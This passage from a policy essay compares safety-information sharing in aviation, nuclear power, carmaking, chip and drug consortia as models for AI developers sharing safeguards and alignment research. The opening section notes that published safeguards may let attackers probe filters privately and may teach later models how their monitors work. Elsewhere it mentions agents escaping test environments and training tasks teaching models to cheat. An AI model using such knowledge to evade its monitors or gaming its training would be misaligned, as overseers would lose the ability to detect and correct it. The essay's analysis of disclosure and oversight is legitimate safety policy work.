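Anthropic published a great deal about both generations. Sharma and colleagues published their rules on chemical weapons, the training method and a list of practical tips for other developers. Cunningham and colleagues gave the formula for combining the two scores, which weights the probe at 55% and the larger filter at 45%. However, Sharma and colleagues withheld some details "to preserve system security", without saying which.

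The tests give some reason to think that publishing this much was safe. Anthropic told the prototype's testers how the system was designed, so the results already reflect attacks by people who knew the design. But the testers could only send requests to the running system, so the results don't show how well it would have resisted someone with a copy of the filters.

Publication also protects people whom Anthropic can't protect alone. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another company's model, so protection against misuse is another weakest-link good. A rival might reasonably have declined safeguards that raised its computing costs by 23.7%, but it would struggle to justify refusing safeguards that add only 1%.

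### What to publish, and to whom

A developer can decide separately whether to publish a safeguard's design, its settings and its known holes. The design is how the components fit together and how to train them. The settings include the trained filters, the scores at which they block a request, and the exact wording of any instructions. The known holes are attacks that still get through. The table gives my judgement of how well each route suits each of the three.

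| | Open release | Delayed release | Members-only exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Usually best, since outsiders can test it and small developers can copy it | Useful if the paper would expose a hole that isn't fixed yet | Excludes small developers for little gain in security |
| **Settings** | Risky, since attackers could practise in private | Safer once the developer has replaced them, unless the new ones are similar | Seldom worth the risk of a leak |
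| **Known holes** | Dangerous before a fix exists | Good for general lessons, once affected developers have had time to fix the hole | Best first step |

Attackers can infer some of a filter's design from its behavior, so secrecy delays them only for a limited time, and it prevents other developers from copying the design. Publishing also carries a risk specific to AI, because published safeguards can enter the training data of later models, which may then contain information about how the filters monitoring them work.

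A rival gains little from a safeguard's settings. Anthropic's probe reads the internal activity of a particular Claude model, so its settings would be useless on GPT-6. What a rival needs is the method for training such a probe, which the paper explains. But an attacker with a copy of the settings could test ways around the probe without the developer noticing or closing their account.

The best evidence on disclosing known holes comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks more likely to start soon after the report, and made them spread faster and reach more of the target population. Security researchers therefore usually tell the supplier first and publish after a delay, which in software is often about a month. Hall and colleagues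 call this practice coordinated disclosure.

AI developers may need longer to fix a weakness before it is published, because several other companies' filters may have the same one. But if everyone waits for the slowest company, that company has no reason to hurry. A fixed deadline would keep pressure on it, and the published report could explain the general weakness without including the requests that exploited it. If companies share findings only through a members' exchange with no such deadline, everyone outside the exchange stays exposed indefinitely.

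Large developers may come to need less outside help finding weaknesses in their safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that Anthropic uses to attack its own filters. The company's goal was for the system to match the combined findings of all its bounty participants. It declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters. This weakens one argument for openness at Anthropic, but smaller developers without such a system still depend on what others publish.

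Developers can also use security as an excuse to withhold safeguards for competitive reasons. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up to the 2004 paper, distinguishes a company's wish to keep attackers out from its wish to beat competitors. A developer could show which motive it has by offering its safeguard design to rivals in confidence. If it refuses even trustworthy rivals that run comparable models, it is probably more worried about competition than about attackers.

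## How do aviation, nuclear power and carmakers share safety information?

In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane defended his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind by citing the airlines as precedent, according to Claims Journal. That week Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, suggested judging success in AI the way people judge it in airlines, partly by how long they have gone without a crash (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

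Airlines share a lot of safety information, mostly reports of what went wrong and procedures for preventing it. Flying became much safer while they were learning to do this. Sharing alignment techniques, however, would be more like Boeing giving Airbus the design of its flight-control software.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. After the investigation exposed this, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains.

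The FAA launched the programme in April 1975 and within months asked the space agency, NASA, to run it. Pilots who have broken a rule are reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences, and NASA has no such power. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), anyone who uses the airspace or works in it can report a mistake or a hazard. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens next:

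1. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
2. NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the sender, stamped as a receipt, and keeps no copy.
3. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who need them, and publishes its wider findings.

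The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, the receipt protects the sender from a fine or suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, the sender reported it within ten days and the FAA hasn't found the sender in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. The FAA reports no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over the program.

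ASRS protects individuals as well as companies. A similar scheme for AI could let an engineer report that an agent had escaped from a test environment without first getting permission from the developer's lawyers.

### Pooled flight data

Flight recorders capture problems that nobody noticed and so nobody reported. In 2007 the FAA and seven airlines began pooling flight-recorder data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which now includes more than 220 aircraft operators by its own count.

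Airlines send their data to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, which keeps it in a form that doesn't identify the airlines. A board with members from government and industry decides which questions MITRE's analysts may study, and all participants receive the results. According to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing*, each airline can also compare its own record with the industry's. For example, an airline can learn whether its pilots make more unstable landings than average, but not which rival makes the fewest.

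One of the first studies looked at systems that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Some of the warnings seemed wrong or overcautious, and pilots were starting to disregard them. Analysts used the pooled data to find what was triggering the false alarms, and changes based on their work reduced the number that pilots reported (FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018)). A single airline would have had much less data.

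### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In response, a White House commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to pursue that target.

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes CAST's method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST began with the kinds of accident that killed the most people. For crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, one team reconstructed ten well-documented cases step by step and proposed 106 ways to prevent them. For accidents during approach and landing, another team proposed 192. A further team assessed whether each proposal was technically possible, affordable and acceptable to the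 public, and reduced the two lists to 13 projects.

Membership of CAST was voluntary, but each organisation had to send officials senior enough to commit it to action. CAST expected all members to support the decisions they had agreed on. Members couldn't pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

By late 2007, CAST's analysts estimated that its projects had eliminated 73% of the fatality risk, a little short of the target. They modelled only the projects' effect on the kinds of accident that had happened before. The FAA later reported that the risk had fallen by 83% between 1998 and 2008. That figure is the total fall from all causes, and the FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

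At least two of the other changes were large. From 1997, small commuter airlines had to meet the same safety rules as large ones. Airlines also installed better terrain-warning systems, which use a map of the ground ahead. The FAA made these systems compulsory in the following decade. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that, as of early that year, no aircraft with a working system had ever had the type of crash the systems were designed to prevent. The company that became Honeywell developed the technology and sold it at a profit, so one of the most effective safety improvements of the period spread through sales and regulation, although CAST also promoted it and pooled data later made it more reliable.

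Part of the improvement may also have been luck, since a run of crashes will probably be followed by some better years even without a new scheme. CAST reduced this problem by measuring risk against a ten-year period, 1987 to 1996. Sharing probably saved lives, especially by helping airlines choose what to fix first, but nobody can say how much of the 83% it accounts for.

CAST estimated that its projects would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

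### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the data had contained warnings for years. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month.

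The airline participated in ASIAS but the army didn't. The airline couldn't see these measurements, and ASIAS had access to them but didn't actively monitor them. The FAA's air traffic organisation had most of the data and still missed the danger. It also resisted controllers' proposals to change the helicopter charts. The NTSB listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor but put more of the blame on the FAA, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path and failing to act on warnings.

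Before the accident, helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Developers that pooled reports about AI agents would likewise need paid staff to search the reports and tell the companies involved, and someone who could insist on a change.

### Inspections by other nuclear operators

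In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. One of the manufacturer's engineers had urged the company to give customers clearer instructions, but it hadn't done so before the accident.

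That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The fullest account here is *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), in which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up its findings. INPO then posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

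Visiting inspectors also took ideas home. This is one of the few arrangements in these industries that spreads tacit knowledge, because visitors can watch how another company's staff work.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president told all the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade at a private meeting, and the head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public, including people who lived near the plants, could not see the grades.

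The industry's mutual insurer could see INPO's grades but not take copies, and it charged better-rated plants less. It also required its members to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the second option, and one that left INPO would probably have had trouble keeping its insurance.

INPO couldn't shut a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. In the mid-1980s INPO inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, and weren't satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and utilities took INPO more seriously after that.

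### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain why utilities accepted this treatment. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they saw badly run plants as a threat to the whole industry.

A utility couldn't move its reactor or easily use it for anything else, and it needed the government's permission to operate. After an accident elsewhere, the NRC could order expensive changes at every plant or stop issuing new licences, as it did for about a year after Three Mile Island. A well-run company could therefore lose a lot of money because of an accident at a badly run one, so it had a selfish reason to help that company improve and to shame it if it didn't.

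Utilities also had less to lose by sharing than AI developers do. Most were regulated regional monopolies, so a utility in Pennsylvania could help one in Ohio without losing customers.

American nuclear plants became more reliable, with fewer emergency shutdowns and less radiation exposure for workers. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check either criticism because INPO's grades are secret.

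The 1986 Chernobyl disaster made the same problem international. In 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which also arranges confidential reviews by staff from other plants. This is encouraging for cooperation between rival countries. But no world regulator or compulsory insurer backs the association, and the owner of Japan's Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, was a member. The association later made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning.

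### How carmakers compare their brakes

Carmakers compete directly, which makes their partnership a closer comparison with AI. They founded the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) with the US road safety regulator in 2018. It is modelled on ASIAS, and MITRE again holds the data. PARTS studies driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking.

Nine companies took part in the second study, published in January 2025: Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Stellantis, Subaru and Toyota. Together they have about 80% of the American passenger-car market. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, they supplied data on about 98 million vehicles of 168 models. NHTSA supplied records of about 21 million crashes reported to the police, and MITRE matched the two datasets.

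The study estimated that automatic braking reduced how often cars hit the vehicle in front, by 46% for models built from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% for those built from 2021 to 2023, WardsAuto reports. Systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%. The study compared cars on the road and was not a controlled experiment, so differences between drivers might explain some of the effect.

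Each carmaker can compare its own cars with the average but can't see a named competitor's results. A company that finds its brakes are worse than average still has to work out how to improve them. The federal government pays the whole cost, and the regulator has one vote on a board that decides by consensus. These terms probably make it easier for carmakers to join, but the consensus rule also lets any of them block a study it dislikes.

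The partnership handles data on cars already on sale. It has not solved the problem of self-driving car companies keeping their crash data private.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines operate aircraft that other companies design, so they can share operating experience without revealing designs of their own. AI developers design their models themselves, so they are more like Boeing than like an airline. The 737 MAX shows how airlines' information-sharing schemes can miss a danger when the manufacturer withholds information.

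Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if an external sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the approval of FAA officials who didn't know how powerful the company had made it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners, which both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

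Boeing had meant every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which about four in five of the aircraft lacked. Boeing discovered this in 2017, planned to correct it in a 2020 update, and didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. It maintained that the aircraft was safe without the alert. A working alert could have helped pilots or mechanics identify the bad sensor, though pilots still wouldn't have learned about MCAS from it.

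All the sharing schemes existed before the 737 MAX crashes. ASIAS studied the MAX in 2019, after the first crash, to examine the risk of the tail moving without the pilots' command. Pilots can report an unexpected dive, but not a flaw in software they've never heard of. Similarly, an AI company's customers can report what an agent did, but the developer may be the only one who knows why.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS. Aviation has a powerful regulator, decades of practice at sharing safety information and strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, but Boeing still did not disclose one design flaw in time.

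### Incidents and practices, seldom designs

The schemes differ in what participants reveal, but none of them routinely requires a company to give competitors its designs.

| Scheme | What participants share | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Accounts of mistakes and hazards | The names of the people and companies involved |
| ASIAS | Trends and averages from pooled flight data | Each airline's own records |
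| CAST | Procedures, training and recommended equipment | Sensitive data, unless the owner agrees |
| INPO | Lessons, good practices and, among chief executives, grades | Grades and inspection reports, from the public |
| PARTS | Average effects of driver-assistance systems | Each carmaker's results and designs |

Nuclear operators came closest to sharing designs, since they worked for decades to make plants more standardised. Companies have sometimes given away a safety invention outside schemes like these, as Volvo did with its seatbelt.

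The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of vulnerabilities and threats. Airlines are therefore a good precedent for sharing incident reports and agreeing on practices, such as how to test an agent before giving it internet access, but a weak one for sharing a training method that might help a rival sell a better model.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Five conditions helped these schemes work, though few schemes had all five. The last column is a judgement about AI in the United States in late 2026.

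| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Nuclear operators insured one another | Mostly no: developers share a reputation but not the bill |
| Legal protection | ASRS limits how the FAA can punish people who report | Partly: Forum members have an agreement among themselves |
| Neutral host | NASA and MITRE hold the data | Partly: the members run the Forum |
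| Regulator | The FAA and NRC can ground aircraft or close plants | Mostly no |
| Common hardware | Many airlines fly the same aircraft | Partly: developers use similar chips, but train different models |

Legal protection may be the easiest to add. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to take their data. By mid-September the proposal was part of an annual defence bill. As described, it would protect companies only from antitrust lawsuits, whereas ASRS also protects the person who made the mistake. Any such protection would have to be narrow, because carmakers have used technical cooperation as cover for collusion on emissions.

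A neutral host matters more when the participants also lobby the government. The Deepwater Horizon commission considered the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, unsuitable to police safety because it had a record of opposing stricter rules. The industry still set up its new safety centre there. The commission also warned that oil companies might find INPO's model harder to copy because their technology was less uniform and more proprietary, which is also true of AI developers' technology.

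A bigger gap is that no federal agency can take an AI model out of service as the FAA can ground an aircraft. California does have a law on frontier AI safety, and OpenAI asked the state in August to add rules to it (Fortune (2026)). Lehane seems to agree that voluntary cooperation isn't enough. Six days before he cited the airlines, he wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports.

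One airline's report is useful to another because both may have the same faulty part. AI developers' models have less in common, although some jailbreaks work on several of them. Businesses that use the same version of Claude or GPT are more like airlines. They could pool reports of that model's failures through a body like MITRE, even if the developers shared nothing with one another.

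## What did semiconductor and drug research consortia share and withhold?

The schemes in aviation, nuclear power and carmaking mostly pool experience with products already in use. Chip makers and drug companies have done research together while competing, which is closer to what a commons of alignment techniques would require. They had to decide which research to share, and several of them later changed that decision.

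### Sematech's shared factory

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, largely because they were better at manufacturing. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that when plants in both countries used the same equipment, the Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips.

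In August 1987 American companies responded by founding Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". A 1984 law had relaxed the antitrust rules on joint research. The 14 members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The federal government paid about half of Sematech's yearly budget of roughly $200 million, and Moore puts the government's total contribution at about $850 million.

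GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) describes the plan's three phases. Members would first make chips with lines 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) in Sematech's factory in Austin, Texas, then match Japan at 0.5 microns, then take the lead at 0.35 microns by 1993. Each member lent engineers, typically for two years, who would take what they had learned back to their employers.

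Sematech made slow progress. According to Moore, it planned two production lines, one using IBM's memory technology and the other using AT&T's. But some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Sematech also found that it couldn't improve manufacturing much without running a factory at full volume, and its charter barred it from selling chips.

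### Why members guarded their processes

Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and a company's process is how it carries them out. The process largely determines the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose processing a wafer costs $1,000, and one company gets 80 working chips from each wafer while a rival gets 50. The first company pays $12.50 per working chip, and the rival pays $20. If the first company explains its process, it gives away most of that advantage.

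William Spencer, who became Sematech's chief executive in 1990, remembers that one member company had told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet" (National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*). Members also kept their best engineers in-house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991), and spent far more on their own processes than Sematech did.

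In its second year, Sematech began to shift from joint work on processes to projects with its members' equipment suppliers. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) say in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* that the main reason was members' reluctance to share processes critical to their success in the market. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) judge in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the original aims had proved hard to achieve, and that the more modest new ones produced significant tangible results.

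Every chip maker that buys a better machine benefits, without having to tell the others how it runs its factory. The companies that made the machines also competed with each other and worried about leaks, so Sematech moved most equipment projects to these suppliers' sites and generally let them keep the intellectual property.

Sematech at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment it had helped develop. It dropped this rule in late 1991 after non-members and suppliers objected. Members kept the right to buy first, which gave them a head start of six to nine months.

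Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left Sematech in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had given up developing processes for advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead.

Cooperation later widened when working alone became too expensive. Intel and IBM had each led the industry to a larger wafer size, and both found that the costs outweighed the benefit of being first. Ham and colleagues report that developing tools for the next size, 300 millimetres, would probably cost more than $10 billion, about ten times as much as the previous change. Sematech set up a subsidiary to work on the new size with 13 chip makers, including companies from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, and ten Japanese companies formed a parallel group. The two groups agreed to accept only two designs for wafer carriers, down from ten for the previous size.

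### Did members do less research of their own?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested how Sematech affected its members' research spending. They used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' spending rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

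That comparison could mislead because many new companies entered the industry. Irwin and Klenow controlled for each company's usual level of research, its research spending the year before, its age, and industry conditions that year. With these controls, membership appeared to lower the ratio of research spending to sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A typical estimate of 1.4 points, applied to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, implies a drop of about $300 million a year, even when their payments to Sematech are counted as research.

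They interpret the fall as less duplication. In their model, a member's useful research is

*E* = *I* + (1 + *λ*)*θS*.

Here *I* is the member's own research, *S* is the total that members pay Sematech, and *λ* is 1 if the government matches their payments. *θ* is the value to the member of a dollar of Sematech's research, compared with a dollar of its own. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches their payments, Sematech's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. A member can then keep *E* unchanged while cutting its own research by 28*θ*% of sales, so its total spending, including the 1% it pays Sematech, falls by (28*θ* − 1)% of sales.

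By my calculation, a fall of 1.4 points implies that each dollar spent at Sematech would replace about 9 cents of each member's own research (*θ* ≈ 0.09). Each member would still save about $2.40 for every dollar it paid in, because 13 other companies and the government were also paying.

The other reading is that members were free-riding. They had to pay their dues, but they could send weaker engineers, reveal nothing and wait for the others' results. They might also have cut research because they felt less pressure to get ahead, as in the spillover model when spillovers are small. Spending would fall in these cases too, but the industry would learn less.

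To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to check whether members' yields improved as fast as before on smaller budgets. If they did, members had probably stopped duplicating work. Project records could also show whether Sematech had taken over the projects that members dropped. Profits are less useful because cutting research raises them for a while under either reading. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether Sematech had any effect.

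Even the size of the fall in members' research is doubtful. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. One estimate published as a fall of 1.04 points came out as 0.01. A dozen of the original 71 companies weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data. Their estimates suggested that members had cut research somewhat, but were still imprecise.

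They also point out that sharing can lead to more research. If two companies split the cost of preliminary work, follow-up projects that neither could have justified alone may become worthwhile.

The best evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. A consortium full of free-riders would probably have produced little worth paying for, so I lean towards the view that members were not free-riding, at least in the work on equipment. A pool of alignment research could reduce this uncertainty by recording which projects its members stop when they join.

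### Drug research without patents

The SNP Consortium began in 1999, when ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, committed about $45 million to finding places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. These differences, called SNPs, help researchers locate genes that affect disease or the response to a drug. Smaller companies were trying to patent SNPs, and the drug companies preferred a public map to paying many patent holders.

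The consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. It released its results publicly, and a 2001 map that combined them with data from the public genome project contained 1.42 million SNPs. The DNA donors stayed anonymous, and each company kept private its own work on which SNPs mattered for its drugs.

The Structural Genomics Consortium, founded in 2003, works on a later stage of drug discovery. It started with about £40 million for three years from the Wellcome Trust, GlaxoSmithKline and Canadian funders. Its scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help chemists design drugs that bind to them. By 2013 it had nine drug company partners and had produced 1,195 protein structures, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. In 2008 it contributed 20.5% of the novel structures released by the Protein Data Bank, the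 main public archive (Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues, 2009, in *SGC*).

The Structural Genomics Consortium takes no patents on its results. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* reports that this policy let it send out thousands of samples with hardly any paperwork. Sponsors could nominate proteins for study, but the consortium kept the nominations confidential, because a company's list would give rivals a good idea of which drugs it hopes to develop. A developer that asked a shared laboratory to study a particular alignment failure would probably want the same confidentiality.

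Over time this consortium's work moved closer to its sponsors' products. It began making chemical probes, small molecules that act on a particular protein and help researchers learn what the protein does. Drug companies then contributed their own probes. *Target 2035* explains that a company first decides whether to patent its probe, then licenses the consortium to make the compound and its data publicly available. A probe can closely resemble an early drug, so companies were sharing something they might once have kept secret.

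### eTOX and the masked molecules

The eTOX project is the closest match to sharing safety findings, because it pooled what drug companies had learned about harm. Companies test candidate drugs on animals before giving them to people, but they seldom publish the results, especially for drugs that fail. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons: the company may still be working on related molecules, journals don't want routine reports, and few people are interested in a failed drug.

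From 2010 to 2016, 13 drug companies, including Bayer, Novartis, Pfizer and AstraZeneca, worked with universities and small firms to put these studies into one database. The project was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, and received €18.7 million over seven years. A nonprofit, Lhasa Limited, held the data as an "honest broker". Each company decided how to classify its own data, using four classes that *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes.

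| Class | What other members could see |
|---|---|
| Public | Everything, and outsiders could ask for it too |
| Non-confidential | The molecule's structure and its toxic effects |
| Confidential | The toxic effects, but not the structure |
| Private | Nothing; the owner used the data to check the project's predictions |

By August 2014 the database covered 1,403 substances, of which 515 (37%) were confidential. Masking their structures made those entries much less useful, because a chemist with a new molecule couldn't search them for similar ones to see whether they had damaged the liver. As a partial remedy, researchers building the project's prediction models could see the hidden structures under secrecy agreements, so members could benefit from the structures through the models without seeing them.

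The work was slow because many reports existed only on paper and companies used different words for the same injury. At the end of 2012, three years in, the database had only 160 substances. By 2014 the project had matched more than 8 million entries to standard terms. The finished database held 8,047 studies, according to the eTOX Consortium's *eTOX summary final report* (2017).

By 2014, several companies were using the database to compare new drug candidates with old ones. Two small firms later took over the prediction system, which is commercially available. These figures measure the project's size and use, but not how many failed drugs or animal tests it prevented.

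Its successor, eTRANSAFE, gathered more than 10,000 studies. Ferran Sanz, its academic coordinator, says companies can share safety data more easily because safety isn't the drug industry's main area of competence (Biotech Spain's *Culmination of the eTRANSAFE project to share data*). Companies compete mainly by finding molecules that work, and they masked the structures of those molecules.

### Who drew the line

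| Consortium | What stayed private | Who drew the line | How it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sematech | Members' manufacturing processes | Members, partly through what they refused to tell one another | From processes to equipment, then to worldwide standards |
| SNP Consortium | How each company used the map | The companies and the charity, at the start | Little, since the project was short |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Sponsors' nominations and their own drug programmes | Sponsors and scientists, through a no-patent rule | Towards drug-like molecules |
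| eTOX | Structures of sensitive molecules | Each company, for its own data | Towards more studies in a successor project |

In each case, companies shared inputs they all needed and kept what made their own products better or cheaper. The government paid half of Sematech's budget but couldn't get its members to share their processes. Clear rules at the start seem to have helped the drug consortia, whereas Sematech's members joined with different ideas of what they would receive.

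### Applying the test to alignment

By this test, developers should share evaluations and basic science. A tool for testing whether models deceive is like Sematech's equipment standards, and a theory of why they deceive is like a protein structure. Each developer still has to use them to build a better model.

Training recipes are more like chip manufacturing processes. Ham and colleagues write that companies often learn the steps of chip making by experiment, without fully understanding why they work, and struggle to repeat them on different machines. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that their training method may not transfer to other models. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have published recipes that a chip maker in their position might have kept secret. A recipe that prevents only rare catastrophes attracts few customers, so it is commercially closer to eTOX's toxicity data, while one that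 makes a coding agent more reliable is closer to a chip process.

Developers could also spread recipes indirectly, following Sematech's example. They buy some of their training data and practice tasks from outside companies, which could fill the role that equipment makers had in Sematech. If a supplier learned that a badly designed task was teaching models to cheat, it could fix the task for all its customers, and none of them would have to describe its training to the others.

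Developers that reported their failures to an intermediary could copy eTOX's confidentiality classes. Rivals could read how an agent misbehaved, but only the intermediary's researchers would see the training details. The intermediary would have to work much faster than eTOX, which took three years to enter its first 160 substances. A rat study from 1995 is still useful because rat biology has changed little since then, but an AI developer may replace its models several times in three years.

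The comparison with AI fails mainly because the harms fall on different people. When a chip process fails, the manufacturer loses money, but outsiders are not harmed. If Sematech's members shared too little, they and their customers bore most of the loss. Drugs can kill people, but a regulator reviews the evidence on each one before a company may sell it. AI developers can release a model without such approval, so if they decide for themselves what is precompetitive, they may not account for the harm to outsiders.

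## Do patent pledges and open licences spread safety inventions?

A company can also share a finished invention with its rivals without joining a consortium, either by promising not to enforce its patent or by licensing a copyrighted document or program to everyone. The usual example is Volvo's three-point seatbelt. The belt itself and the laws that made people fit and wear it deserve most of the credit for the million saved lives that people often attribute to Volvo's generosity.

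### Volvo's seatbelt

Nils Bohlin worked on ejector seats at the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. At the time, Volvo's cars had fixing points for a diagonal chest belt, but its buckle sat at the ribs and could injure soft organs in a crash, according to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*.

Three-point belts existed before Bohlin's. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven applied for an American patent on one in 1951 and received it in 1955, and Bohlin's patent cites theirs. A Swedish belt of 1952 also came close, but its single floor anchorage put unnecessary stress on the body (Volvo Cars' *Standard safety belts*).

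In his American patent, *Safety belt*, Bohlin objected that existing combinations of chest and hip straps pressed down on the spine and put much of the load on the seat's backrest, which could bend or tear loose. His belt was a continuous loop that ran from a mounting behind the shoulder, across the chest to a buckle on the floor at the other side of the seat, and back across the hips to a second floor mounting. The car's frame took the load, and the wearer could fasten the belt with one hand.

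Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on its three-point seat belt in August 1958 and received an American patent in July 1962. It let other carmakers use the design free, though accounts differ on when. Volvo Cars writes that it did so immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963. Neither quotes any licence terms. American patents at the time lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so the exclusive rights Volvo gave up in the United States would have ended in 1979 anyway.

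### Fitting belts and wearing them

Volvo delivered the first car with the belt as standard in August 1959. By 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had safety belts of some kind, according to the German patent office (DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*).

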